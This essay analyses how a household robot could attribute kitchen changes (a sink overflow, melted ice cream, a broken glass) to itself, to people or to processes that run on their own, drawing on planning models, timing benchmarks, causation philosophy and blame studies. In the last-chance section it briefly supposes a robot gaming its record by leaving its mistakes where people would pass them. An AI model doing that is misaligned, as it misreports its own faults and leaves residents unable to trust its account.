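Planning programs have long described the world in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which defines each action by what must be true beforehand and what the action changes. In the classical version, changes are instantaneous and nothing happens unless the agent acts. In 2002, Maria Fox and Derek Long proposed PDDL+, which adds processes and events to describe worlds that change by themselves. A process changes a quantity for as long as its conditions hold, and an event happens as soon as its condition is met. Opening a tap is an action, the rising water is a process, and the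 overflow when the water reaches the rim is an event. A designer has to write all of this by hand, including the rates.

Liang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *ExoPredicator*, developed a method that learns such models from a few examples. Each process has a condition at the start, a condition that must hold throughout, an effect, a delay and a strength. Three processes in the kitchen could look like this:

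| Part | The sink overflows | The ice cream softens | The oven switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition at the start | The tap is open and the drain can't keep up | The tub is out of the freezer in a warm room | The timer is running |
| Condition throughout | The same | The same | Nobody cancels the timer |
| Effect | Water on the floor | Soft ice cream | The oven is off |
| Delay | Depends on the level and the flow | Perhaps 25 minutes, give or take | Exactly 30 minutes |

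The delay is a probability distribution, since ice cream doesn't soften on schedule. The strength determines how likely the effect is once the delay is over. If W is the strength of the process and V the strength of the general tendency of things to stay as they are, the probability that the effect happens at that moment is

p = eᵂ / (eᵂ + eⱽ)

If two processes with the same effect are due to act at the same moment, their strengths add up. This makes the change more likely, but the formula doesn't specify how much of the change to attribute to each process.

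Liang and colleagues call a process "exogenous" if it runs by itself once its conditions hold, whoever created those conditions. A jug filling under a tap that the robot opened is exogenous, while the robot's own actions, such as turning the handle, are "endogenous". The label describes how a change happens and doesn't determine who is responsible for it. If a post-task check never attributed exogenous changes to the robot, it would fail to attribute any flood the robot started.

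In their definition, the simulated world at each moment consists of the facts that are currently true, a list of effects due later, and the history so far. Comparing two scans covers only the facts, so it leaves out the overflow, which at 14:25 is still on the list of later effects.

### A robot that learned about spilling

Liang and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tabletop environments, where a robot had to make coffee, water plants, boil water, topple dominoes or steer a ball with fans. The robot already knew its own skills, such as picking up a jug. It had to learn the processes that run on their own from one or two training tasks, each with one demonstration, and then from its own practice. Language models proposed conditions for each process, and the method used a statistical test to choose among them. The robot was then given 50 new tasks per environment, with more objects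 or harder goals. Liang and colleagues repeated the whole procedure five times.

| Environment | Learned model | Model written by hand | No learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 99.3% | 99.3% | 0% |
| Growing plants | 93.3% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Boiling water | 92.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Dominoes | 98.7% | 97.3% | 62.0% |
| Fans | 97.3% | 97.3% | 0% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix, as the main text gives only "over 80%" for the plants and the boiling water. Either way, the robot solved nothing in four of the five environments without a model of outside processes, but a few examples were enough for it to plan around growing plants and filling jugs.

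The failures in the boiling task matter most for a household. In that task, water spills when the tap runs with no jug under it or when the jug under it is already full. The robot learned only the first of these conditions. A kitchen sink can also fill up and overflow under a running tap, but a robot with this model would predict no spill because there is a sink under the tap.

The program also seems to have learned little about the empty case, since its values for spilling barely changed from the ones all processes start with, a strength of about zero and a delay of about one time step. By contrast, it learned that a jug takes about 33 time steps to fill, with a spread of about seven.

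That single figure would not be enough for a sink that is already half full. The language model's instructions are to define one end state, such as "full", for anything that progresses, and to ignore the earlier stages. PDDL+ would suit the sink better because it can track the water level as a number.

Two of the method's shortcuts would also affect attribution. Before learning, the program discards every change that one of the robot's own actions can explain. This is reasonable on a tabletop where nobody else acts, but in a shared kitchen it would bias attribution towards the robot, as Eppe and Bhatt's rule does. The program also assumes that at most one exogenous process can cause each effect, but water on a kitchen floor can come from a sink, a burst hose or a dropped ice cube. Liang and colleagues suggest that describing effects in more detail could make it possible to tell the processes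 apart.

### The half-full sink

Suppose vegetable peelings have partly blocked the drain. The tap delivers 6 litres a minute and the drain takes 4, so the sink gains 2 litres a minute. The sink can hold 20 litres and was empty when the robot opened the tap at 14:20. At the 14:25 check it contains 10 litres and the floor is dry.

time left = (capacity − level) / (inflow − outflow) = (20 − 10) / (6 − 4) = 5 minutes

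The sink overflows at 14:30, after the check has ended. If the robot's next job starts at 16:00, that job's first scan will record a wet floor as the starting state. A robot that compares only the two scans of each job would never put the flood on a change list, even though it opened the tap.

To catch this, the check has to project each running process forward, using the current level, the rate of change and the limit to calculate when the process will reach that limit. It also has to account for anything that might interrupt the process first, such as a resident coming back to use the sink.

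The rate is the hardest of these to get from a picture. If the drain took 5 litres a minute instead of 4, the robot would have ten minutes, and if it took 3, the robot would have a little over three minutes. In the five seconds that SafeStage watches after the job, the water would rise by about a sixth of a litre. If the robot's camera can read the level to within a litre, its estimate of the time left after two minutes of watching could be anywhere from 1.7 to 7 minutes, when the true figure is 3.

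The action log gives a better answer without waiting. The robot opened the tap at 14:20, and if the sink was empty then, 10 litres after five minutes means 2 litres a minute. With the same error of up to a litre, the estimate at 14:25 of the time left before overflow would lie between 4.1 and 6.1 minutes. A real drain empties water slightly faster as the water gets deeper, so the sink would overflow somewhat later than this.

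The robot doesn't need this much precision before acting on the tap. The overflow will happen only if the tap stays open throughout, and the robot, which opened it, can close it in a few seconds. The projection matters more for processes the robot can't or shouldn't stop.

In principle, the check would have to continue until every process the robot started had ended, which could take two hours if the robot started the dishwasher. A more practical method is for the robot to stop what it safely can, list the remaining processes with the time each is due to end, and look again at those times. The list has to carry over from one job to the next. Otherwise, a robot that started a washing machine in the morning would attribute the resulting puddle in the afternoon to somebody else, because its afternoon log has no entry for the machine.

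When the robot returns at the due time, it may find something it didn't predict. *Representing Plausible Beliefs about States, Actions, and Processes* (Klassen, 2021) describes in logic how an agent can then revise its beliefs, including those about processes still running. Much as in history-based diagnosis, the agent starts with the explanation that needs the fewest abnormalities and moves to the next if new evidence rules it out. A robot that expected a fuller sink but found the level unchanged might first suppose that the peelings had washed through. If it then found the tap shut, it would conclude that someone had closed it.

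### How well robots keep time

Predicting that a sink will overflow at 14:30 is of little use to a robot that can't act by then. In *RoboClock*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested more than 30 systems on 60 simulated tasks where success depends on timing, such as flipping a pancake when its underside is golden or turning off a tap before a bowl overflows.

They scored each system in three ways. One score ignores timing and counts only whether the robot did the job. Another adds the time limits but stops the clock while the system computes its next move. The last lets the clock run. These are the results at the easiest level, averaged over all 60 tasks:

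| System | Job done | Done on time, clock stopped during computing | Done on time, clock running |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, with extra training | 12.8% | 10.3% | 8.3% |
| OpenWAM-α, with extra training | 14.8% | 10.0% | 3.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 24.5% | 18.2% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 22.8% | 19.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 21.8% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.5% | 13.7% | 1.0% |

The first two systems are policies that control the arms directly. Zhao and colleagues trained them on demonstrations of 45 of the tasks, and neither completed any attempt at the other 15. The remaining four are general models that operate the robot through a set of tools and were not trained on these tasks. People operating the arms remotely finished every task and met the time limits in 96% of attempts, so the tasks are feasible.

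Much of the difference between the last two columns comes from thinking time. In the tap task, the bowl has room for 0.8 to 1.4 litres. At the medium level, water runs in at 6 litres a minute, so the bowl overflows after 8 to 14 seconds. Thinking time would matter less for the sink, where the kitchen robot has five minutes. But most attempts in the table failed even without time limits, so having more time wouldn't make these systems reliable.

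A smaller experiment bears more directly on whether a robot has learned a process or only a schedule. Zhao and colleagues trained π0.5 on laboratory tasks, including one where the robot puts a reel of film into a bath, waits 12 seconds and lifts it out. In the usual version, the robot had to lift the reel 16.0 seconds into the attempt. It lifted the reel at 16.1 seconds on average and succeeded in six of ten attempts.

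They then changed the instruction to 15 seconds, which moved the correct moment to 19.0 seconds. The robot still lifted the reel at 16.1 seconds and failed all ten attempts. When they put the reel in 0.6 seconds late, the robot again lifted it too early and failed every time. When they shortened the wait to 9 seconds, the robot never lifted the reel before the deadline.

The policy seems to have learned to time the lift from the start of the attempt instead of from when the film entered the bath. With a sink, the same mistake could cause an overflow. A robot trained to fill an empty 20-litre sink at 2 litres a minute would run the tap for ten minutes, but a half-full sink would be full after five.

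Other failures came from misreading the process. In a titration task, the robot has to close a valve when a liquid turns pale pink, after 18 to 20 millilitres have flowed in. In one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 knocked the valve shut after 0.7 millilitres. In another, GPT-6 Astra closed it only when the liquid was already strongly pink.

*RoboClock* measures whether a robot acts in time and includes no questions about who started a process. Zhao and colleagues also simplified the physics of some processes and compressed some of the times. Still, a robot that can't wait the right number of seconds for a film bath probably can't be trusted to estimate when a sink will overflow, so it's safer to base the check on a simple calculation from the log than on the policy's estimate of time.

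### The ice cream that would have melted anyway

Suppose the resident put the tub on the counter at 13:55, and that it starts to soften after 25 minutes in a warm kitchen. The robot reached it at 14:05, when it had been out for ten minutes. These are four things the robot could have done:

| What the robot does | When the tub starts to soften |
|---|---|
| Stands still from 14:00 | 14:20 |
| Pushes the tub aside at 14:05, as it did | 14:20 |
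| Pushes the tub up against the hot oven at 14:05 | Earlier, say 14:15 |
| Puts the tub in the freezer at 14:05 | It doesn't |

The first two rows both give 14:20, so under the inaction baseline the robot had no effect on the ice cream. If the robot had pushed the tub against the oven, it would be responsible under this baseline only for the ice cream softening five minutes earlier.

This is the wrong answer for a robot whose job was to put the shopping away. Given its instructions, the natural standard is the last row, which shows what would have happened if the robot had done its work. Compared with that outcome, the robot's failure accounts for the whole difference between hard and soft ice cream. Corcoll and colleagues objected to the inaction baseline on similar grounds, arguing that a game character who stays beside a bomb causes its own injury.

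Using "doing the job" instead of inaction as the baseline needs some limits. The robot must have been able to do the job, so the comparison would be unfair if the freezer was full or its door was too stiff for the gripper. The baseline should also include only what the job covers, or every undone chore in the house would count as an effect of the robot.

### Can doing nothing be a cause?

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether failing to act can cause something, often using the example of an unwatered plant. If a plant dies because a neighbour forgot to water it, it seems natural to say that the forgetting caused the death. But the plant would also have lived if a stranger across town had come over and watered it, and nobody says that the stranger killed it. Similarly, if ice cream melts on the kitchen counter, the cat also failed to put it in the freezer, but we wouldn't say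 that the cat caused it to melt.

Helen Beebee, in *Causing and Nothingness* (2004), concludes that absences are not causes. The neighbour's failure to water the plant can help explain why it died, but the cause was physical: the plant dried out. On this view, a change list should name the warm kitchen as the cause of the soft ice cream and put the robot's failure in a separate note.

Ned Hall's *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004) lets us keep both intuitions by distinguishing production from dependence. One event produces another if a connected chain of events leads from the first to the second. A result depends on something if the result would not have happened without it. The warm air produced the softening, but the softening also depended on the robot not using the freezer.

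A check can't rely on production alone, even though physical contact is easier to verify than what a robot should have done. Opening a tap removes the barrier holding the water back but doesn't push the water out. Jonathan Schaffer pointed out in *Causes Need Not Be Physically Connected to Their Effects* (2004) that a gun works the same way, since pulling the trigger releases a catch that had kept a spring from uncoiling. If removing a barrier didn't count as causing, someone who fires a gun would not cause the shot, and the robot would not have caused the flood.

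In *Causation by Omission* (2005), Sarah McGrath instead accepts that omissions can be causes and uses norms to limit which ones count. Roughly, a failure to act is a cause if it would have been normal for that person to prevent the result. So the failure of the neighbour who promised to water the plant counts as a cause, but the stranger's does not. Paul Henne, Ángel Pinillos and Felipe De Brigard reported experimental evidence in *Cause by Omission and Norm* (2017) that norms also guide which omissions ordinary people pick out as causes. Putting the tub in the freezer was normal for a robot told to put the shopping away, but not for the cat, so on McGrath's account only the robot's failure to do it would count as a cause of the melting.

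The objection to McGrath's approach is that it makes a question of fact depend on what ought to happen. This is less troubling for a household robot than for a physicist, because the resident wants to know what went wrong and the robot has a record of its instructions.

### Four rules for whose process it is

These arguments suggest four rules that a designer could write into a check. Applied to the kitchen, they give different answers:

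| Rule | Sink overflowing at 14:30 | Soft ice cream | Oven off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiation: who started it? | Robot | Resident | Resident |
| Control: who could have stopped it? | Robot | Robot and resident | Robot and resident |
| Duty: who had the job of stopping it? | Robot | Robot | Nobody |
| Last chance: who could have stopped it last? | Robot, unless somebody comes in before 14:30 | Robot | Robot |

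Initiation is the easiest rule to apply, since the log has an entry for every process that the robot started deliberately. Its weakness is that when the robot and a person each supply part of the starting condition, the answer depends only on who acted second. If the resident's peelings blocked the drain in the morning and the robot opened the tap at 14:20, the rule attributes the flood to the robot. If the robot had opened the tap in the morning and the peelings had gone in at 14:20, the rule would attribute the same flood to the resident.

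A rule based on control attributes too many changes to the robot. The robot could have cancelled the oven timer any time before 14:20, so by this rule the oven is off partly because of the robot. The rule would also make a more capable robot responsible for more of what happens in the house, simply because it can reach more switches. But knowing who could stop a process still helps in deciding what to do next.

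Duty gives the most natural answers in the table, as long as the robot knows what its duties are. The instruction to put the shopping away covers the ice cream but not the hob, though a household could add a standing rule that the robot must deal with unattended burners. The robot should also be able to hand a duty back. If it couldn't open the freezer and told the resident at 14:10 that the ice cream was still on the counter, the resident would then be responsible for saving it.

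The last-chance rule has a legal precedent in Davies v Mann, an English case of 1842. A man had left his donkey on a road with its front feet tied, and a speeding wagon ran it over. The court let the owner recover his loss, even though he had been careless, because the driver could still have avoided the animal with ordinary care. American courts developed this into the doctrine of last clear chance, but most have since replaced it with rules that divide the loss by each side's share of the fault.

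Courts abandoned this rule because it gave all-or-nothing answers, but it has another flaw when applied to a robot. Suppose the resident walks through the kitchen at 14:27, sees the tap running and assumes that the robot needs the water. Because the resident had the last chance to prevent the flood, it no longer counts as the robot's doing. A robot that learned from its own record under this rule could improve its score by leaving its mistakes where people would walk past them.

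A check could record who started a process and who had the job of stopping it as separate facts, rather than choosing a single rule. For the sink, both entries would name the robot. For the ice cream, the entries would be the resident, who left the tub out, and the robot, which was told to put it away and didn't. That is more accurate than naming either of them as the cause, and the resident learns what to expect next time.

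The oven needs only one of the two entries, because a resident set the timer and the oven switched off as intended, so nobody had the job of stopping it. If the resident had asked the robot to set the timer, the robot would have started the process, but on the resident's instructions, so its log should include the request along with the button press.

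## What the order of events can prove when nobody was watching

The robot's log records when the robot opened the tap, and the oven records when its timer ran out, so any argument about those events concerns responsibility. The robot saw the glass whole at 14:04 and in pieces at 14:25, but neither the log nor any camera recorded when it broke.

The glass's observation window runs between those two times, from the last sighting of the old state to the first sighting of the new one. *Perceptual Reasoning*, a paper on how an artificial agent could draw conclusions from its senses, explains why such windows are unavoidable. An agent can't monitor the whole world all the time, so it gets only snapshots of small parts of it at scattered moments. A change between two snapshots could have happened at any point between them.

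The window varies from item to item, because the robot looked at different things at different times:

| Change | Window | Length | What would narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass broken | 14:04 to 14:25 | 21 minutes | A glance at the counter during the job |
| Mug on the counter | 14:06 to 14:25, if it ever reached the rack | 19 minutes | A picture of the rack at 14:06 |
| Chair moved | 14:00 to 14:25 | 25 minutes | A camera facing the chair |
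| Hob on | 14:00 to 14:25 | 25 minutes | The hob's own log, which gives 14:18 |

### Who could have done it

The robot can rule out anyone who was away for the whole window in which the change happened, but not someone whose whereabouts are unknown for even a minute of it. If the resident had left the house at 14:02 and the front door had stayed shut until 14:30, they couldn't have knocked the glass over during that time. Working out who did it by elimination also requires a complete list of suspects. *Monotonic solution of the frame problem*, a paper on logic for reasoning about action, provides this list through "explanation closure" rules, which list every action that can produce a given type of change. A rule for the glass might be that a whole glass breaks only if the robot, a resident or a pet hits it. If the robot can rule out all but one of them, the one left must have done it.

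Even a proven absence rules out only direct contact. Someone who set the oven timer at 13:50 and left the house at 13:55 would still have caused the oven to go off at 14:20. Someone could also have left the glass hanging over the edge of the counter before 14:04, and a slammed door could then have made it fall.

The order of events can rule out a possible cause, but it can't show which of the remaining ones was responsible. Suppose the robot's log shows only one reach close enough to touch a glass, at 14:09, and the robot later found the glass broken. The resident's visits at 14:10 and 14:18 also came before the robot found it, as did anything the cat had done by then, so any of the three could have broken the glass. If the robot's only reach had been at 14:26, after it found the glass broken, that reach could not have been the cause.

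The order of events can also be unclear. Effects can come late. For example, the robot nudges the glass to the edge at 14:09, and the glass falls when the cat brushes past at 14:12. A robot that looked only for the last event before the fall would attribute it only to the cat.

Clocks can disagree too. If the hob's clock runs three minutes slow, an event it logged at 14:18 really happened at 14:21, so the resident switched the hob on after the robot opened the tap, not before. The robot can correct for this when it turns the hob off, because both logs will record that event and the difference between the two times is the clock error. This correction can't help with two changes that happened between the same two scans. If the robot finds a moved chair and a broken glass in the same scan, it can't tell whether the chair hit the counter before the glass fell.

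### The stolen car

A program may unintentionally assign a time to a change when the evidence doesn't establish one. *The Logic of Persistence* (Kautz, 1986) deals with rules that let a program assume that things stay as they are until something changes them. Programs need such rules because nobody can check every minute that a parked car is still there.

A simple version of the rule prefers histories with as few changes as possible, but it gets a standard example wrong. A loaded gun points at John at time 1, and somebody fires it at time 3, so John should be dead at time 4. The rule also accepts a history in which the gun becomes unloaded without explanation and John lives. Kautz fixed this by preferring histories in which earlier facts last as long as possible, so the gun stays loaded until the shot and John dies.

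Kautz ended the paper with a case that the remedy does not handle. He leaves his car in the car park in the morning and learns at time 1000 that it has gone. By his rule, the car stayed there until the last possible moment. But a thief could have taken it five minutes after he parked, and Kautz has no reason to think that it disappeared seconds before he looked. He concluded that the program needs a richer theory of causes, because the order of events is only a substitute for one.

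Later researchers named this the stolen car problem. *Explanation in the Situation Calculus* (1993) uses it to compare two ways of reasoning backwards. One deduces what must have happened, and the other looks for events that would explain the observation. History-based diagnosis does the second when it inserts an outside event into the log.

In the kitchen, Kautz's rule would date every unseen change to just before the second scan. By then the robot has finished its work and its arms are still, so under this rule it could have caused almost none of the changes. Dating every change to the start of the window would be just as arbitrary. The robot should store the whole window and treat every moment in it as possible until there is evidence for a particular moment.

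### Three suspects and one glass

Ranking the remaining possible causes requires probabilities. Lee and Wang (2018), in *A Probabilistic Extension of Action Language BC+*, add them to a version of Iwan's example, in which a robot has to carry a book from one room to another. The robot has a 0.3 chance of failing to pick up the book, a 0.2 chance of dropping it and a 0.1 chance of failing to enter the second room. Afterwards the book isn't in the second room, and their program computes that the most probable cause is a failed pick-up. If the robot also saw the book in its hand after picking it up, the most probable cause is a drop. If it then finds that it isn't in the second room itself, the most probable cause is a failure to enter.

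The most probable cause may still be far from certain. If the three faults are independent and the robot has one chance to drop the book, about 50% of deliveries fail (1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9). A failed pick-up occurs in only about 60% of those failures.

The same method works for the glass, here with invented figures. Suppose that over the 21-minute window the robot's one reach has a 1% chance of breaking the glass, the cat has a 2% chance and the resident has a 0.2% chance, and that only one of them broke it. The chances add up to 3.2%, so the robot's share is 1/3.2, or 31%. The cat's is 63% and the resident's is 6%.

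The robot then checks its log and finds a spike in the force on its arm during the reach. In this example, a spike occurs in 80% of reaches that knock a glass over and in 4% of harmless ones, perhaps because the arm touched the counter. If the cat or the resident broke the glass, the robot's reach was harmless, so the 4% applies to them. Each suspect's new share is its original chance times the chance of a spike if it was the culprit, divided by the total for all three:

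| Suspect | Chance of breaking the glass | Chance of a spike if so | Product | Share before the log | Share after the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 1% | 80% | 0.800% | 31% | 90% |
| Cat | 2% | 4% | 0.080% | 63% | 9% |
| Resident | 0.2% | 4% | 0.008% | 6% | 1% |

If the log showed no spike, the robot's share would fall to about 9% rather than zero, because one knock in five leaves no spike.

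All of this depends on the starting figures. The next table changes one of them at a time:

| What is different | Robot's share before the log | Robot's share after a spike |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 90% |
| The cat's chance is 10% | 9% | 66% |
| The cat's chance is 0.5% | 59% | 97% |
| The robot's chance is 0.2% | 8% | 65% |
| An unlisted cause has a 1% chance | 24% | 86% |
| 20% of harmless reaches produce a spike | 31% | 65% |

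After the spike, the robot is the most likely cause in every row, because a spike is much more likely if the robot hit the glass. The cat would be equally likely only if it broke a glass in one in five such time windows. But the robot's probability ranges from 65%, which is a fair suspicion, to 97%, which is close to proof.

A manufacturer could measure in a laboratory how often knocks produce spikes, and the robot could count the spikes in its own harmless reaches. The chances for the cat and the resident are harder to measure because that has to be done in the home itself.

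### How often people move things

Researchers have measured how often people move things in kitchens, but not how often they break them. In *HD-EPIC* (2025), a set of self-recorded first-person videos from home kitchens, people pick up 9.2 objects and put down 9.0 per minute on average. At that rate, a resident picks up about eighteen objects in two minutes of cooking, so even a short visit can explain many changes.

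The moves come in bursts. Ghosh (2026), in *Motion Belief Action*, used the same recordings, with 19,620 moves in nine kitchens, to predict whether an object is still where somebody last put it. About a quarter of the time, somebody picked the object up again within 30 seconds. Ghosh therefore models the chance that an object is still in place after a time r as

S(r) = w × e^(−ar) + (1 − w) × e^(−br)

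Here w is the share of quick pick-ups, a is their rate, which is the same for all objects, and b is a slower rate specific to each object. Just after somebody puts down a colander, the model gives a 68% chance that it will still be there two minutes later. Once the colander has been there for a minute, the chance that it will stay another two minutes rises to 93%.

Including the quick pick-ups made the model's predictions more accurate. Ghosh measured the average squared error, which was 0.076 for the full model, 0.101 without the quick pick-ups, and 0.141 with a single rate for all objects. An older method, the persistence filter, came close to the full model at 0.081, and the difference may be due to chance.

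These rates come from people working in a kitchen, who were often picking up things they had just put down themselves. They may not apply to a mug that a robot put in a rack while the resident was elsewhere. A brief search found no measured rate for a whole home over a whole day.

### When routines change

Rates learned in one month can be wrong in the next. *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) simulates homes with two or three residents and 76 to 104 objects in eight or nine rooms. On day 14, one resident falls ill and stays home for ten days, which changes where some of their things are kept. For example, a glass now tends to be by the bed. The robot answers questions about where objects are by looking in up to three rooms. Nobody tells it about the illness, so it can learn about the change only from what it sees in those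 rooms.

The study compared several kinds of memory. The simplest, called last-seen, lists the rooms where the robot has seen each object, and the robot tries the latest one first. Two others show a language model the object's past sightings, and one of these also includes notes the model writes about the household. Over ten homes and 31 days, the robot's first choice of room was right in 82% to 86% of cases with these three memories. With two memories that kept only written summaries, it was right in 76% and 77%.

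Accuracy fell sharply when the routine changed. These are the figures for the objects that the illness moved:

| Memory | Right first room, days 10 to 13 | First day of illness | First day after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last-seen | 81.6% | 33.5% | 42.2% |
| Past sightings | 81.0% | 35.2% | 49.6% |
| Past sightings and notes | 85.3% | 34.0% | 63.5% |

In a longer run with three homes, the same resident fell ill again on day 32. The last-seen memory lost 59 percentage points on the first day of the first illness and 31 on the first day of the second. When Wang and Srivastava deleted the sightings from the first illness, the second loss rose to 61 points. The two summary-only memories each lost about as much the second time as the first. The written notes recorded where things had gone, but none of the 426 notes that placed an object in its sick-day room mentioned that anyone was ill.

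The study tested finding objects in simulated homes where the robot never misidentifies anything. It didn't test attribution, which would have the same problem. A robot that learned its rates while the resident was out at work all day would rate it very unlikely that the resident had moved something at two in the afternoon. If the resident then stayed home sick, on the first day the robot would tend to attribute the resident's changes to itself or the cat.

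The results also support keeping the raw sightings, which took up less than 75 kilobytes a day. But deleting the record after each job would protect the household's privacy, and some homes may prefer that even if it leaves more changes unexplained.

### Narrowing the window

The robot can avoid relying on uncertain rates by shortening the window. A good time to look is just after one of its own riskier movements. For example, glancing at the counter just after each reach past something fragile would take a second or two. A people-tracking system could cover the time when the robot's cameras point elsewhere.

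The robot can also scan a room each time it leaves and returns. If it scans the kitchen when it goes to the hall for more shopping at 14:12 and again when it comes back at 14:15, any object moved between the two scans was moved while the robot was away. Scans before and after each of the resident's visits would separate changes made during the visit from earlier and later ones, although the robot and the cat might also have been active during the visit.

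Each look takes time, so the robot needs a rule for when to look again. Ghosh's rule is to do so when the probability that an object has moved is greater than the penalty for looking, on a scale where the penalty for acting on an object that has gone is 1. If the penalty for looking is 0.2, the robot should recheck a colander that it last saw two minutes ago, just as somebody put it down, because the probability that it has moved is 0.32. It shouldn't recheck one that had already rested for a minute when last seen, because the probability is only 0.07. This rule is for finding objects, whereas for attributing a change, a look is most useful when the possible causes would produce different results.

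The glass shows how much the choice matters. Take the case with the force spike, where the robot's share is 90%. Suppose that the cat was equally likely to break the glass at any moment in the window, that the resident's small chance divides equally between the two visits, and that the resident answers truthfully:

| Extra evidence | Robot's share |
|---|---|
| None | 90.1% |
| The resident says they didn't break it | 90.9% |
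| The resident says it was already broken when they came in at 14:18 | 93.3% |
| The robot looked at 14:11 and saw it broken | 96.3% |
| The robot looked at 14:11 and saw it whole | 0%, unless the robot had pushed it towards the edge |

Asking the resident "Was it still whole when you came in?" is more useful than asking "Did you break it?", which is nearly useless here because the resident was never a strong suspect. The answer shortens the window for everyone, and the question is less likely to offend. The look at 14:11 helps most, because it came two minutes after the robot's reach and leaves the cat only seven of the original 21 minutes.

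Mühlbacher and Steinbauer, in *Knowledge-Aware Execution of Programs in IndiGolog* (2014), built this idea into a language for programming robots. Their program keeps the best-ranked explanations from history-based diagnosis and counts something as known only if it holds in all of them. When the robot doesn't know enough to continue, the program chooses the sensing action most likely to rule out some of the explanations.

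In their example, a robot tries to move an object to a second room, checks for it there and doesn't detect it. Either the robot failed to pick the object up or its sensor was wrong. The robot wastes a trip if it goes back when the sensor was wrong, and fails its task if it continues when the pick-up failed. A second look in the room rules out one explanation. They worked this through on paper, reported no trial on a robot, and list the running time of this step as an open problem.

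### When "undetermined" is the right answer

If no safe test exists, Mühlbacher and Steinbauer's program stops. A post-task check can instead record the cause as "undetermined" and move on. Statisticians have studied when to decline to answer since at least 1970, when C. K. Chow published what Ghosh calls the classical reject rule. In effect, the rule is to withhold an answer when a mistake is expected to do more harm than not answering.

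The threshold for naming a cause is 95%, based on the assumption that a wrong name is 20 times as bad as an open entry. The robot's share is 90%, so the entry for the glass should be "undetermined", even though the robot is by far the most likely cause. If the robot had looked at 14:11 and seen the glass broken, it could name itself as the cause.

The robot should also withhold an answer when its confidence depends on a rate that nobody has measured. If the cat's chance could be anything from 0.5% to 10%, the robot's share could range from 97% down to 66%, and only the top of that range passes the test.

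"Undetermined" is the wrong answer while a cheap test remains, such as opening the dishwasher to look for the mug.

Even when the cause is undetermined, the robot can record the time window, note that the front door stayed shut, which excludes anyone outside, and list the remaining suspects with each one's share of the probability and the figures used to calculate it. It can also start reaching more slowly near glasses, which does little harm even if the cat was responsible. If the resident later mentions that the glass was whole at 14:18, the robot can recalculate the shares from the stored evidence.

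## When the robot is wrongly blamed or wrongly cleared

The harm from naming the wrong cause depends on who or what is blamed, but the 95% threshold for naming a cause was based on the assumption that every wrong name is 20 times as bad as an open entry. If the robot records that it broke a glass when the cat did, the household trusts the robot a little less and the maker may get an unfair complaint. If the robot wrongly records that the cleaner broke the glass, she could lose her job.

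If naming the wrong culprit is c times as bad as leaving the entry open, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1 − 1/c. So if wrongly blaming the robot is 4 times as bad as an open entry, the threshold for the robot falls to 75%, while a person's stays at 95%. The robot should then name itself if it is 90% likely to have broken a glass, but leave the entry open if the cleaner is 90% likely to have broken it.

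Different thresholds would distort the totals, though. If ten glasses break and the robot is 80% likely to be the cause each time, the log will list it as the cause of all ten, when the expected number is eight. Anyone counting the robot's breakages should therefore add up the probabilities instead of counting how often the log names it.

### How people divide the blame

Residents will also make up their own minds about blame, and several studies have looked at how people do this when a robot is involved. In *Attributing Blame to Robots* (2021), Furlough, Stokes and Gillan had participants read about tasks that a human and a robot had failed together, then divide the blame between the human, the robot and the circumstances. Overall, participants blamed the human most and the circumstances least.

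The result depended on how the text described the robot. According to the summary in Stedtler and Leventi's *Who is responsible?* (2025), participants blamed a non-autonomous robot about as much as the circumstances, and an autonomous one almost as much as the human. Nobody in the study met a robot, but Kim and Hinds (2006) found the same tendency in a laboratory task, where people gave a more autonomous robot more of both the credit and the blame. Stedtler and Leventi also cite a study with the opposite result, in which people held partners more responsible if they seemed to have less agency. If people in homes also blame autonomous robots more, a maker that advertises its robot as autonomous will attract more blame for the same broken glass.

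In *Meet My Sidekick!*, Moore, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a real robot, a Stretch 3 with a wheeled base, a camera on a mast and one arm. They recruited 45 people, mostly students, and analysed the answers of 36, with 12 in each of three groups. One group met a single character called Ping. Another met two characters, Ping and Pong, who shared the whole robot. In the third, Ping controlled the head and base and Pong controlled the arm. The robot did the same work in every group, and only the voices, wording and some small movements differed.

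The robot made planned mistakes in two tasks. While sorting blocks, it failed to grasp one and dropped another off the table. While arranging blocks in a row with the participant, it swept them all onto the floor. Afterwards, participants blamed one character, both, or neither.

In the sorting task, 8 of the 12 people who had met a separate arm character blamed Pong. When the characters shared the body, 8 of 12 blamed both. Chance would not easily explain this difference between the groups (p = 0.04). In the arranging task, 7 of 12 blamed Pong in one group and 7 of 12 blamed both in the other, but that difference could well be chance (p = 0.29). Moore and colleagues suspect that the sweep looked like a joint mistake because the base had to turn as well as the arm. If so, the participants interpreted the physical evidence sensibly.

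All 12 people who met only Ping blamed Ping both times, but they had little choice because the form didn't list the maker or the circumstances as an answer. The mistakes were also minor, and Moore and colleagues say more serious failures need testing.

They suggest that designers could give the jobs most likely to fail to a minor character, so that people keep trusting the robot as a whole. That may help people keep working with a clumsy robot, but it would be a bad idea in a robot that reports its own mistakes, because one company built both characters and the resident can't learn the cause from "Pong did it".

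People can also blame themselves for what a robot did. In *Human strategies for correcting 'human-robot' errors during a laundry sorting task*, Barnard, Galvez Trigo and colleagues (2025) told 42 participants that they would be working with a trainee robot. The robot, "Laundrobot", was played by an actor in mirrored sunglasses. Participants directed it to put twelve pieces of laundry into four baskets. For 16 participants, the actor made no deliberate errors. For the other 26, the actor deliberately got six of the twelve items wrong, usually by using the wrong basket, and then either helped to correct the errors or left that to the participant.

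Some participants apologised for the deliberate errors or doubted their own instructions. Participants said "sorry" 31 times while handling items that went wrong and 15 times with the others, although at most half of the items went wrong. They said "please" 420 times with the items that went wrong and 244 times with the others. These are raw counts without significance tests. People also say "please" more often when they have to repeat a request, and they may be politer to an actor than to a machine.

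Even so, the study is a reason not to treat an apology as a confession. A resident who finds the mug on the counter might say "Sorry, did I leave that there?" when the robot's gripper had dropped it. If the robot took this as an admission, it would wrongly clear itself.

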